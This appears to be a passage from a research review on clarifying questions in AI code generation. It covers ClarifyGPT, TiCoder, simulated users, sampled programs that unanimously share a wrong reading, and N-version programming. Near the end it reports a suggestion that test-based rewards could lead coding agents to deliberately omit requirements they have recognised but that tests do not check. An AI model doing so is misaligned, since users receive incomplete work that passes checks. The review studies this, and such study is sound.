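| Reported mental effort and strain (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% wasn't. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the strain participants reported. The differences in time could be due to chance, though judging the tests added no noticeable delay. Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, later described the study as small-scale and reported that most participants preferred TiCoder.

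The researchers chose tests that would remove one or two wrong programs if the participant answered correctly. People using TiCoder therefore had three or four programs to inspect instead of five, which would by itself make the task easier, and they could use the two tests to check the rest. The researchers had also clarified the wording of the tasks. The one about lowercase letters and underscores, for instance, now specified exactly two sequences. They wanted participants to know what the program should do, so the study measures how well people recognise a correct program, not whether TiCoder helps someone notice that their own request was ambiguous.

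Fakhoury and colleagues then tested seven models on the full benchmarks, with the reference program answering the questions. With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, one yes-or-no answer raised pass@1 from 67.1% to 81.6%, and four more raised it only to 83.7%. When the simulated user also supplied the correct output, the scores were 84.8% after one question and 85.8% after five. TiCoder only selects from 100 samples, and at least one of those was correct for 87.4% of the tasks, so it couldn't have scored much higher.

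Part of that first jump may come from TiCoder's ranking of the programs rather than from the user's answer. The 67.1% is the score of a randomly chosen sample, while TiCoder returns the program that passes the most generated tests. The comparison doesn't include a score for this ranking without any answers.

Fakhoury and colleagues report an average improvement of about 46 points within five questions, but the gains in their results average only about 33 points across all seven models, even with outputs supplied. The three chat models, the strongest of the seven, gained between 16 and 22 points.

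### Wrong answers and "don't know"

People can misunderstand questions that a reference program would answer correctly. One of the study's tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder proposed 0 as the output for [1, 2, 4, 6], every participant who saw the test correctly accepted it. When it asked participants to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. They had presumably looked for a gap between the listed numbers and forgotten that 0 was also missing.

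After such a mistake, TiCoder removes every correct program. The user can then at best notice that none of the remaining programs is right. The participants who accepted 0 might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it, so the yes-or-no version may have succeeded partly because the suggestion was correct. Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip a question essential, because unsure users would otherwise have to guess.

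In the simulated experiments, the only such option was "undefined", used whenever the reference program crashed on an input. In one MBPP task about counting zeros, the test that TiCoder ranked highest used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference program crashed too, so the answer was "undefined" and no programs were removed. A real user might also reply that they don't know or don't care, which a simulation based on a reference program leaves out.

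### How real users differ from simulated ones

Simulated users are easier for an assistant to work with than people are. In the customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. Simulated users can also be too well informed. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT-based simulator corrected an opinion that it was supposed to hold.

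Some differences between simulated and real users are easy to adjust. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of real users', and instructions to be less polite reduced some of the mismatch. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) models its simulated developers on types found in real coding sessions, such as people who make vague requests or change their minds. But the simulated developers still answer from a complete requirements document, while a real user may not have decided every detail before being asked.

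Simulated users can also hide ambiguities. In ClarifyCodeBench, Fang and colleagues' simulated user answers a question only if it matches a recorded one. Otherwise, it replies that there is no ambiguity. This stops the hidden tests from leaking into the answers, but the reply is false if the model has found a real ambiguity that the annotators missed.

None of these experiments can show how many questions a programmer would tolerate. Mu and colleagues' participants had agreed to answer about 120 questions each, and Fakhoury and colleagues' participants judged two tests per task. Simulated users don't get bored, and they are less likely than people to leave a conversation. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students rated an assistant's clarifying questions, but their ratings don't show whether they would tolerate being interrupted by those questions while working.

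*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers' ordinary use of coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands on their own. The agents rarely asked for clarification. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, often to correct the agent or report a failure, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Many of those corrections probably had nothing to do with ambiguity, and the developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Still, if a question prevents even a few corrections, many users would probably find it worth answering.

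Answering questions may also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of the people, an assistant asked two questions before it made a recommendation. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted unchanged 76% of the correct responses, compared with 61% in the other group, and 52% of the responses that broke one of the stated requirements, compared with 39%.

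People accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the mistake concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another part. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses followed the preferences people had just given. None of the tasks involved code, and the effect may be weaker for programmers because they can run tests. But pass@1 wouldn't measure it at all, since the hidden tests are the same whether or not the user has answered a question.

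## How often do all the samples agree on the wrong reading?

Task 294 in MBPP is to find the maximum value in a "heterogeneous" list, one that mixes numbers and strings. In Richter and Papadakis's experiments, the sampled programs skipped the strings and returned the largest number, which for `["a", 3, 7.5]` is 7.5. The benchmark's tests accept only the largest whole number, which is 3 in this example. Since the programs agree, ClarifyGPT would treat this requirement as clear and return a program that fails.

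Most programmers would probably have written the same thing. A nearly identical task in w3resource's *Python* exercises comes with a solution that ranks whole numbers above everything else. The exercise's only example is `['Python', 3, 2, 4, 5, 'version']`, which contains no decimals, so the answer is 5 under either reading. The solution crashes on `['Python', 7.5]` because it compares a decimal with a string. Its author probably wasn't thinking about decimals. If the MBPP task has a similar history, its "intended" reading may be a side effect of how someone chose to skip the strings.

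Richter and Papadakis say that a task shows *semantic collapse* when all its samples fall into one behaviour cluster. They call the collapse *detrimental* when none of the samples passes the hidden tests. The outputs alone don't show whether a collapse is detrimental, since the programs in the example above would also have formed a single cluster if they had all returned 3.

Detrimental semantic collapse covers every case where all the samples agree but are wrong, whatever the cause. In Task 294 the cause is a shared misreading, but the term also covers cases where the model interprets a hard problem correctly and makes the same mistake in all ten samples.

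### The experiment

Richter and Papadakis tested three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run on consumer hardware. By default, they drew ten programs per task and clustered them by their outputs on the benchmark's own test inputs, so programs in the same cluster pass or fail the hidden tests together.

They used the original texts of HumanEval, MBPP and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published since January 2025, along with deliberately unclear versions from two earlier projects. The MBPP versions come from Larbi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to write an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of each task. Five researchers reviewed these versions and judged 85% to be natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw. The team corrected the rest by hand.

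The unclear HumanEval and LiveCodeBench tasks come from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5-mini remove one stated constraint from each task's text. For example, an instruction to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list was changed to say "into the input list". The task kept its worked example, which still showed where the number should go.

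### How often the samples agreed, and how often they were wrong

On the original texts, which most researchers treat as clear, unanimous failures made up about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model.

Unclear wording made the samples more varied on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's incoherence rose by a factor of 2.79. But on a large share of tasks, the samples did not vary at all. The table shows how often all ten samples behaved alike on the unclear MBPP tasks.

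| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 56.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 50.3% | 57.4% |

ClarifyGPT's rule would therefore have triggered no questions about half to three-quarters of these requirements, even though all of them were deliberately made unclear. Larger samples help, as the earlier comparison of sampling budgets showed, but even with 25 samples, all the programs agreed on 24% to 62% of the tasks.

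Some of the figures for Qwen3-32B look doubtful. Its figures for the incomplete tasks match GPT-4.1-mini's to the decimal at all four sample sizes, which is unlikely for two unrelated models. For the ambiguous tasks, its figure also falls from 73.0% to 23.8% with 25 samples, while the other two models' figures fall by only six or seven points. Without Qwen3-32B, the range at ten samples is 50% to 66%.

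All the samples agreed on the same wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of the unclear MBPP tasks, which is 1.45 to 5.5 times the rate on the original texts. The published figures for GPT-4.1-mini are detailed enough to work out what happened on the remaining tasks.

| Unclear version | All agree, right | Disagree, at least one right | Disagree, none right | All agree, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 27.3% | 18.5% | 31.2% | 23.0% |
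| MBPP, incomplete | 23.8% | 17.6% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 7.4% | 10.5% | 32.4% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 65.2% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.4% | 12.1% | 34.6% | 31.9% |

The case that ClarifyGPT is designed for, shown in the second column, always accounted for less than a fifth of the tasks. On every version except HumanEval, it was less common than disagreement among programs that were all wrong.

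The table also shows that when all ten samples agreed, they were right 86% of the time on HumanEval, 54% on ambiguous MBPP tasks and 13% on contradictory ones. Agreement is therefore good evidence of correctness for some kinds of requirement and nearly worthless for others, and the user has no direct way to know which kind they have written.

### Why questions increase silent errors

Richter and Papadakis then ran ClarifyGPT's dialogues with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. After each answer, GPT-4.1-mini wrote new samples. If they still disagreed, it asked another question; otherwise the dialogue ended.

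The next table calls unanimous failures "silent" errors, because they lead to no further question.

| Unclear version | Pass rate without questions | Pass rate after dialogue | Pass rate on original text | Silent errors: at start | After one question | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
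| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 73.6% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the dialogues raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, but silent errors more than doubled. Both could rise because a dialogue stops only when all the samples agree, and samples that agree pass or fail together. Every task therefore ends with either a correct program or a silent error, so the final share of silent errors is 100% minus the pass rate. For the ambiguous tasks, that is 100 − 51.3 = 48.7%. The same calculation holds for the other rows.

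Before any questions were asked, a single program was wrong on 63.6% of the ambiguous tasks. Silent errors accounted for 23.0 points of this, and the other 40.6 points came from tasks where disagreement among the samples gave a warning. By the end, the program was wrong on 48.7% of tasks, with no disagreement left to warn of the errors.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* cites the rise after one question, to between 37% and 77% on the MBPP versions, to argue that questions based on sampled differences can miss the point that matters. The numbers are correct, but leaving out the pass rates makes asking look harmful. On the ambiguous tasks, the first question raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 46.8%, and later questions added 4.5 points.

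The dialogues can't change the initial silent errors, because those tasks never lead to a question. It is fairer to judge the questions only on the tasks where GPT-4.1-mini asked one. The estimates below combine the two previous tables and assume that the dialogues started from samples like those in the main experiment.

| Unclear version | Tasks with a question | Right before questions | Right after |
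|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50% | 18% | 48% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 44% | 20% | 63% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 43% | 9% | 15% |
| HumanEval | 24% | 26% | 74% |
| LiveCodeBench | 47% | 8% | 11% |

When the model asked questions, the answers helped a great deal on three of the five versions. They helped it write new correct programs, not just choose the best of the original ones. On ambiguous MBPP, GPT-4.1-mini ended with a correct program on at least 5.5% of all tasks even though none of its first ten samples had been correct.

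Still, about half of the ambiguous tasks that led to a question ended in failure, although the simulated user knew exactly what the program should do. Richter and Papadakis attribute this to questions that concern only an edge case, such as the empty list in the earlier example. Once the user answers such a question, the programs may all agree, which ends the dialogue with the main mistake uncorrected.

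The contradictory tasks hardly improved, perhaps because the false instruction stayed in the requirement next to the user's answers. But on HumanEval, the final pass rate came within 1.2 points of the score on the original text. Most HumanEval tasks contain worked examples, so the unclear versions were missing less information.

Agreement among the samples was no better evidence of a correct program after a dialogue than before it. On the ambiguous tasks, when the samples agreed, the program was correct 54% of the time before the dialogues and 51% afterwards.

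### How many of these failures are misreadings?

A unanimous failure is a shared misreading only if the samples all implement one reading and the user wanted another. The measured rates also include at least two other kinds of failure.

First, some of the rewritten descriptions no longer specify what the tests check. One MBPP task was originally to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. Larbi and colleagues' incomplete version is "Write a function to check if two numbers differ." Another task, to get the n smallest items from a dataset, became "Write a function to get items from a dataset." Nobody could guess the missing condition from the first incomplete version, and a programmer would have little reason to ask about it, since the sentence makes sense without it.

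The contradictory versions are worse. In one, the task is to find the first duplicate in an array, followed by the instruction "return last one". In another, the task is to find the missing number in a sorted array, "but always return the first number." A program that follows the second half of either text fails the tests, so GPT-4.1-mini's 49.7% on these tasks is weak evidence of how often people would receive the wrong program in ordinary use.

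Reviewers of the MBPP texts checked that each text was natural and had the intended flaw, but not that it still allowed the original behaviour. For Orchid, Yang and colleagues also required reviewers to confirm that the original behaviour remained a plausible reading, though the digit-product task that lost the word "odd" still got through. Even with this check, vague wording reduced the share of HumanEval tasks that at least one of five samples solved. The drop was 6 to 16 percentage points across six models released between 2023 and January 2025. These figures confirm, on other texts and models, that the intended reading is often missing from the samples, but they don't show how many of the failures were unanimous.

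Writing a requirement with two good readings is harder than making one vague. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, a model tried to turn 125 MBPP problems into tasks with a choice between two defensible conventions, such as whether a negative radius should raise an error. It declined for 47 of them, and only 40 tasks remained after automatic checks, review and later corrections. Larbi and colleagues, by contrast, rewrote every one of their problems. If most short programming tasks have no second reading that anyone would defend, many of these rewritten versions must be unclear in some less natural way, and 23% to 55% is probably too high an estimate of shared misreadings.

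The second kind of failure occurs when the model cannot solve the problem. Contest problems are hard, and removing a constraint from them barely changed the rate of unanimous failure, which was 0.92 to 1.00 times the original rate. Akli and colleagues explain that a contest problem usually gives the same information several times, in the description, the input limits and the worked examples, so the model can recover the removed constraint.

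One problem, for example, asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The unclear version leaves out "distinct positive". Read literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low. But the text still gives 18 as the answer for n = 5 and k = 4, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and this suggests that the integers must be distinct and positive.

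Across ten models, Akli and colleagues' changes to LiveCodeBench problem texts turned failures into passes about as often as they turned passes into failures (a ratio of 0.99). On HumanEval the ratio was 0.40. In one contest problem, deleting an upper limit on road lengths led a model to the right algorithm. The limit and an accompanying warning about very large numbers seem to have together led the model towards a wrong formula.

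So the unanimous failures on 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks mostly reflect difficulty. The dialogues also support this, since even a user who knows the intended behaviour can't supply the algorithm. Contest problems can still cause misreadings, though. Fang and colleagues describe one that originally stated that a stack always has at least one card. The model wrote correct code when that sentence was included, but when it was missing, the model asked no questions and wrote a program based on a wrong interpretation.

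Comparing results on the same task with and without the missing detail is a good way to tell whether a model misread the task or couldn't solve it. Comparing GPT-4.1-mini's totals this way gives a rough idea of how many unanimous failures the unclear wording added.

| Benchmark | Original text | Unclear text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% | +11.9 points |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% | +21.2 points |
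| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% | +38.6 points |
| HumanEval | 3.0% | 11.0% | +8.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% | −0.5 points |

The differences are rough estimates of shared misreading. They include texts that no longer match their tests, which pushes the figures up, and leave out misreadings of the original texts, such as task 294, which pushes them down. For this model on ambiguous MBPP and HumanEval, the rate seems to be about one task in ten. It could be quite different for ordinary requirements, since nobody selected these texts to match what users write.

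Hidden tests can also miss errors, which would make the measured rates too low. For larger coding tasks, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' tests and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. It backed each finding with a new test that the reference solution passed and the submitted one failed. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real changes to Python projects, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long projects. The tests for short functions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are much more thorough relative to the size of the task, so the problem is probably smaller there. But if ten programs share a mistake that the tests don't cover, Richter and Papadakis count them as a success.

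### Evidence from later models

Newer models have replaced all three that Richter and Papadakis tested. The closest later experiments support parts of their account but don't measure the same rate.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 tasks that each had two defensible conventions. For 36 of them, general rules determined in advance which convention the imagined user wanted. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose the other convention on 10 of those 36 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 11, about 30% each. This is a cleaner test of misreading than the rewritten MBPP tasks, because both conventions are reasonable and the functions are easy to write. But these counts are based on each model's usual choice, and the paper doesn't report how often all the samples for a task agreed.

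The same work shows how a practical system could miss a real disagreement. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test on which the two conventions gave different results. Richter and Papadakis's main figures avoid this problem because the benchmark's own tests always separate a passing program from a failing one.

*TestJack* covers larger tasks and more recent agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yao and colleagues classed 29 of the 113 tasks (about a quarter) in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, as underspecified because most of the solutions that passed had left out the same unstated requirement. In one of these tasks, the user can send a program's output to a file by writing the format, a colon and the file's path. The task description doesn't mention paths that contain a colon. The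 reference solution handles them, but many of the agents' solutions don't, and no official test checks for them. Because tasks were classed as underspecified only when many solutions shared an omission, the result can't show how often an unclear task leads to disagreement instead.

*ClarEval* (2026) tested whether coding agents ask about ambiguous instructions and found the same pattern. When an agent had only one turn, the most common failure was to ignore the ambiguity and write code based on the most likely assumption. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" some data might always delete the rows with missing values.

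## Why do samples share a misreading, and do different models share it too?

Ten samples from one model all come from the same probability distribution. Suppose a requirement has two readings, and each sample has a 95% chance of following the one the user didn't want. Even though the draws are independent, all ten samples will follow the wrong reading about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). At 99% per sample, this rises to about 90%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the 95% case needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the intended reading at least once.

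How often samples share a misreading depends on both how often the model is wrong and how strongly it favors one reading of each requirement. Suppose a model picks the wrong reading half the time overall. If it had a 50% chance of error on every requirement, all ten samples would be wrong on about one requirement in a thousand. If it instead had a 99% chance of error on half of the requirements and a 1% chance on the other half, all ten would be wrong on about 45% of all requirements.

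### Where a strong preference might come from

Samples could share a misreading simply because the company running the model stores an answer and sends it again. Richter and Papadakis guarded against this by spreading their requests over different sessions and access keys. They also found unanimous failures with both open and closed models.

Conventions in the training data are a more likely cause. Python's `sorted` function and most tutorials use ascending order, so a model trained on them will probably write an ascending sort unless told otherwise. This helps most users, who want the conventional reading, but fails those who want something else and don't realise they need to say so. The explanation is plausible, but Richter and Papadakis did not trace any misreading back to training examples.

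Post-training may strengthen these preferences. In this later stage, developers reward a model for answers that people like or that pass tests, which should shift probability towards a few well-rewarded answers. One could measure the effect by giving the same ambiguous requirements to a model before and after post-training, but Richter and Papadakis tested only finished models.

Yao and colleagues suggest that rewards could also lead an agent to leave out an unstated requirement that it has recognised. A reward based on tests gives no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check, and the software around a coding agent often instructs it to make minimal changes. Several agents could therefore share an omission without having misread anything.

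There is better evidence that programs from one model resemble each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the structure of programs from twelve models, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical code. For C++, the average similarity was 0.76 between programs from the same model and 0.55 between programs from different models. Within-model similarity ranged from 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 to 0.88 for Gemma 3, with no clear relation to model size.

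Asking for variety hardly changed how similar the programs were. One of the three prompts in the experiment requested an unconventional or creative solution, but programs written under the same prompt were only 0.02 to 0.03 more similar than programs written under different ones. However, structural similarity is indirect evidence of how the models read the requirements, since two nearly identical programs can sort in opposite directions.

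### The same problem with human programmers

Engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models could write code. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all of the programs and uses the majority's output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, the majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

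Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two systems that each ran two programs and treated disagreement between them as a warning. The one in the Airbus A310 disconnected the automatic control of the wing flaps and slats if the outputs stayed too far apart, and the one on the Swedish railways turned the signals red. Some supporters of multi-version programming proposed testing two programs on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed. ClarifyGPT's consistency check relies on much the same assumption about requirements, treating them as clear when the sampled programs agree.

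Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and wrote in Pascal. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

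Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight of them failed. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

Misreadings probably caused few of these failures. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it before the experiment. Students still made the same mistakes even though they could ask questions by email and everyone received the answer if a question revealed a general flaw.

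Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

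### Why independent teams fail together

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that programs can fail together even if the teams never influence each other. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. For that particular input, two teams fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over a random input $X$ gives

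$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

where the second step is the definition of variance. The first term is what one would predict by multiplying the average failure rates. The variance measures how much harder some inputs are than others, and it can't be negative. Joint failures match the simple prediction only if all inputs are equally hard.

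Suppose programs fail with probability 0.9 on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest. The average failure rate is 9%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail $0.09^2 = 0.81\%$ of the time. They actually both fail $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1\%$ of the time, ten times as often. The difference, 0.0729, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program has a 90% chance of failing too.

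The same formula works for misreadings if we replace inputs with requirements and let $\theta$ be the chance that a sample follows an unintended reading. In the earlier example with chances of 99% and 1%, the average is 50%, but two samples are both wrong 49% of the time instead of 25%.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs developed in different ways. If methods A and B have failure probabilities $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

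$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. If method A could fail only on one tenth of the inputs and method B only on a different tenth, they would never fail on the same input. A and B can be two language models, and a second model is most useful when it tends to fail on different inputs from the first.

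### Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, so it was mostly done for safety-critical systems. Language models have made it cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using the original specification. They combined 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program or crashed immediately, and only four gave wrong answers.

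On the million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The others often failed on the same tests. The table shows the number of tests on which at least two programs failed.

| Programs | Number | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The repeated 419 suggests that programs in all three languages failed on the same set of inputs. Ron and colleagues also compared programs in pairs, leaving out programs that never failed. Of the 52 pairs written with the same coding tool, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs written with different tools, 87 (55%) did, so changing the tool made only a modest difference.

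Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle contains them. The specification was clear, so this was a shared error rather than a misreading.

Two other conditions did expose an ambiguity. The specification doesn't settle whether a program should compare the angle between two lines directly or use the angle on the other side. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the experiment compares decimal numbers with a small tolerance, so the methods give different answers in very close cases. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed. Ron and colleagues say that most errors trace back to weaknesses in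 the specification, but their analysis of the faults supports this only if "weaknesses" includes parts that are clear but difficult.

They also took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one program failed 10,469 times, and leaving it out would lower the single-program average to about 173 without any voting. Voting works well against one bad program but much less well against a mistake that many programs share.

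### Twelve models on contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues ran a much larger experiment but used older models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each of the twelve models wrote five programs for every combination of 224 contest problems, five languages and three prompts, which produced about 200,000 programs. The prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and the request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

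The study measured whether two programs failed together by comparing the number of failures they shared with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests, and every test is equally likely to be among the failures, they should share $F_1F_2/T$ failures on average. For example, programs that fail four and five of ten tests should share two. Sharing four would be about 2.4 standard deviations above chance.

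Averaged over all pairs, shared failures were 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's result, because some tests are harder than others and any group of programs will tend to fail the hard ones together. Separating edge cases from ordinary inputs removes only some of that effect.

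The comparison between models is more informative. Two programs from the same model were 0.36 standard deviations further above chance than two from different models, and 0.78 further on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues also worked out how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement real groups achieved. These are the results for groups of five:

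| What the group varied | All five alike | At least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models was the only change with a large effect, and even then the vote achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the pair with the least overlap in their failures, and groups of five drawn from those two achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Still, no combination beat the best model alone. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

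The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of looking at overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the layout. In another group, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

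Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with precise specifications and one correct behaviour, so their results are about shared errors, too. They also count two programs as failing together when both fail the same test, even if their wrong outputs differ. ClarifyGPT would detect the different outputs and ask a question. Programs that share a misreading are harder to detect because they usually give the same output.

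### Do different models misread the same requirements?

Yang and colleagues measured how often pairs of programs written from ambiguous text differed on at least one test, both within single models and after pooling the programs from all five models. The single-model averages in this table come from their published figures.

| Tasks | Programs compared | Clear text | Ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|
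| HumanEval | Same model (average) | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| HumanEval | All five models pooled | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Same model (average) | 23.9% | 31.5% |
| BigCodeBench | All five models pooled | 51.0% | 57.3% |

Different models disagree much more often than samples from one model, but most of that disagreement is not caused by ambiguity. On BigCodeBench, 51% of the pooled pairs differed even when the text was clear, and ambiguity added only about six percentage points. This is partly because the pool includes CodeLlama-34B, which rarely wrote a correct program for these tasks. On HumanEval, ambiguity nearly doubled disagreement within a model but raised it by only a fifth in the pool. Disagreement between two of these models was therefore weaker evidence of an unclear requirement than disagreement between samples from one model.

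None of these figures measure how often two models chose the same wrong reading. Yao and colleagues' TestJack audit includes two clear examples, both from the DeepSWE benchmark.

The first task asked for a flag that records whether a log window is following the end of the log, but didn't define the flag for when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution always makes it false in that case. In all 30 runs that Yao and colleagues audited, the agents made it true whenever the view was at the end. The second task was to report when a monitored website recovers, after a set number of successful checks. If two successes are needed, the reference solution resets its counter before reporting, so it reports a count of 0, whereas all seven audited runs reported 2.

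The audited runs covered every model that had passed the official tests for these tasks, and those tests didn't check the disputed behaviour. Comparing the models would have revealed nothing. Both of the agents' readings are sensible, and a user might well prefer them to the reference solution's, so it would be harsh to call them mistakes. One added sentence in each description would have made the intended behaviour clear. Yao and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate unclear descriptions, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

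Yao and colleagues' rule for classing tasks as underspecified relies on most models leaving out the same unstated requirement. They acknowledge that the rule could wrongly give that label to a task that the models have all misread in the same way.

### When does a second model help?

Suppose we replace five of the ten samples with samples from a second model. The first model still follows the wrong reading 95% of the time, so its five remaining samples all do so with probability $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$. How much the change helps depends on how often the second model follows the same wrong reading.

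| Second model | Chance that all ten samples share the wrong reading |
|---|---|
| Follows the wrong reading in 50% of samples, independently | 2.4% |
| Uses one reading for the whole task, wrong on half of tasks | 39% |
| Has the same 95% preference as the first | 60% |
| Always follows the same wrong reading | 77% |

The first two rows describe models with the same average error, 50%. In the first row, the second model's five samples are all wrong with probability $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$, and multiplying by 77% gives 2.4%. In the second row, they are all wrong half the time, which gives 39%. In the last row, the change raises the probability above the original 60%, because it replaces five samples that might have included the intended reading with five that never do.

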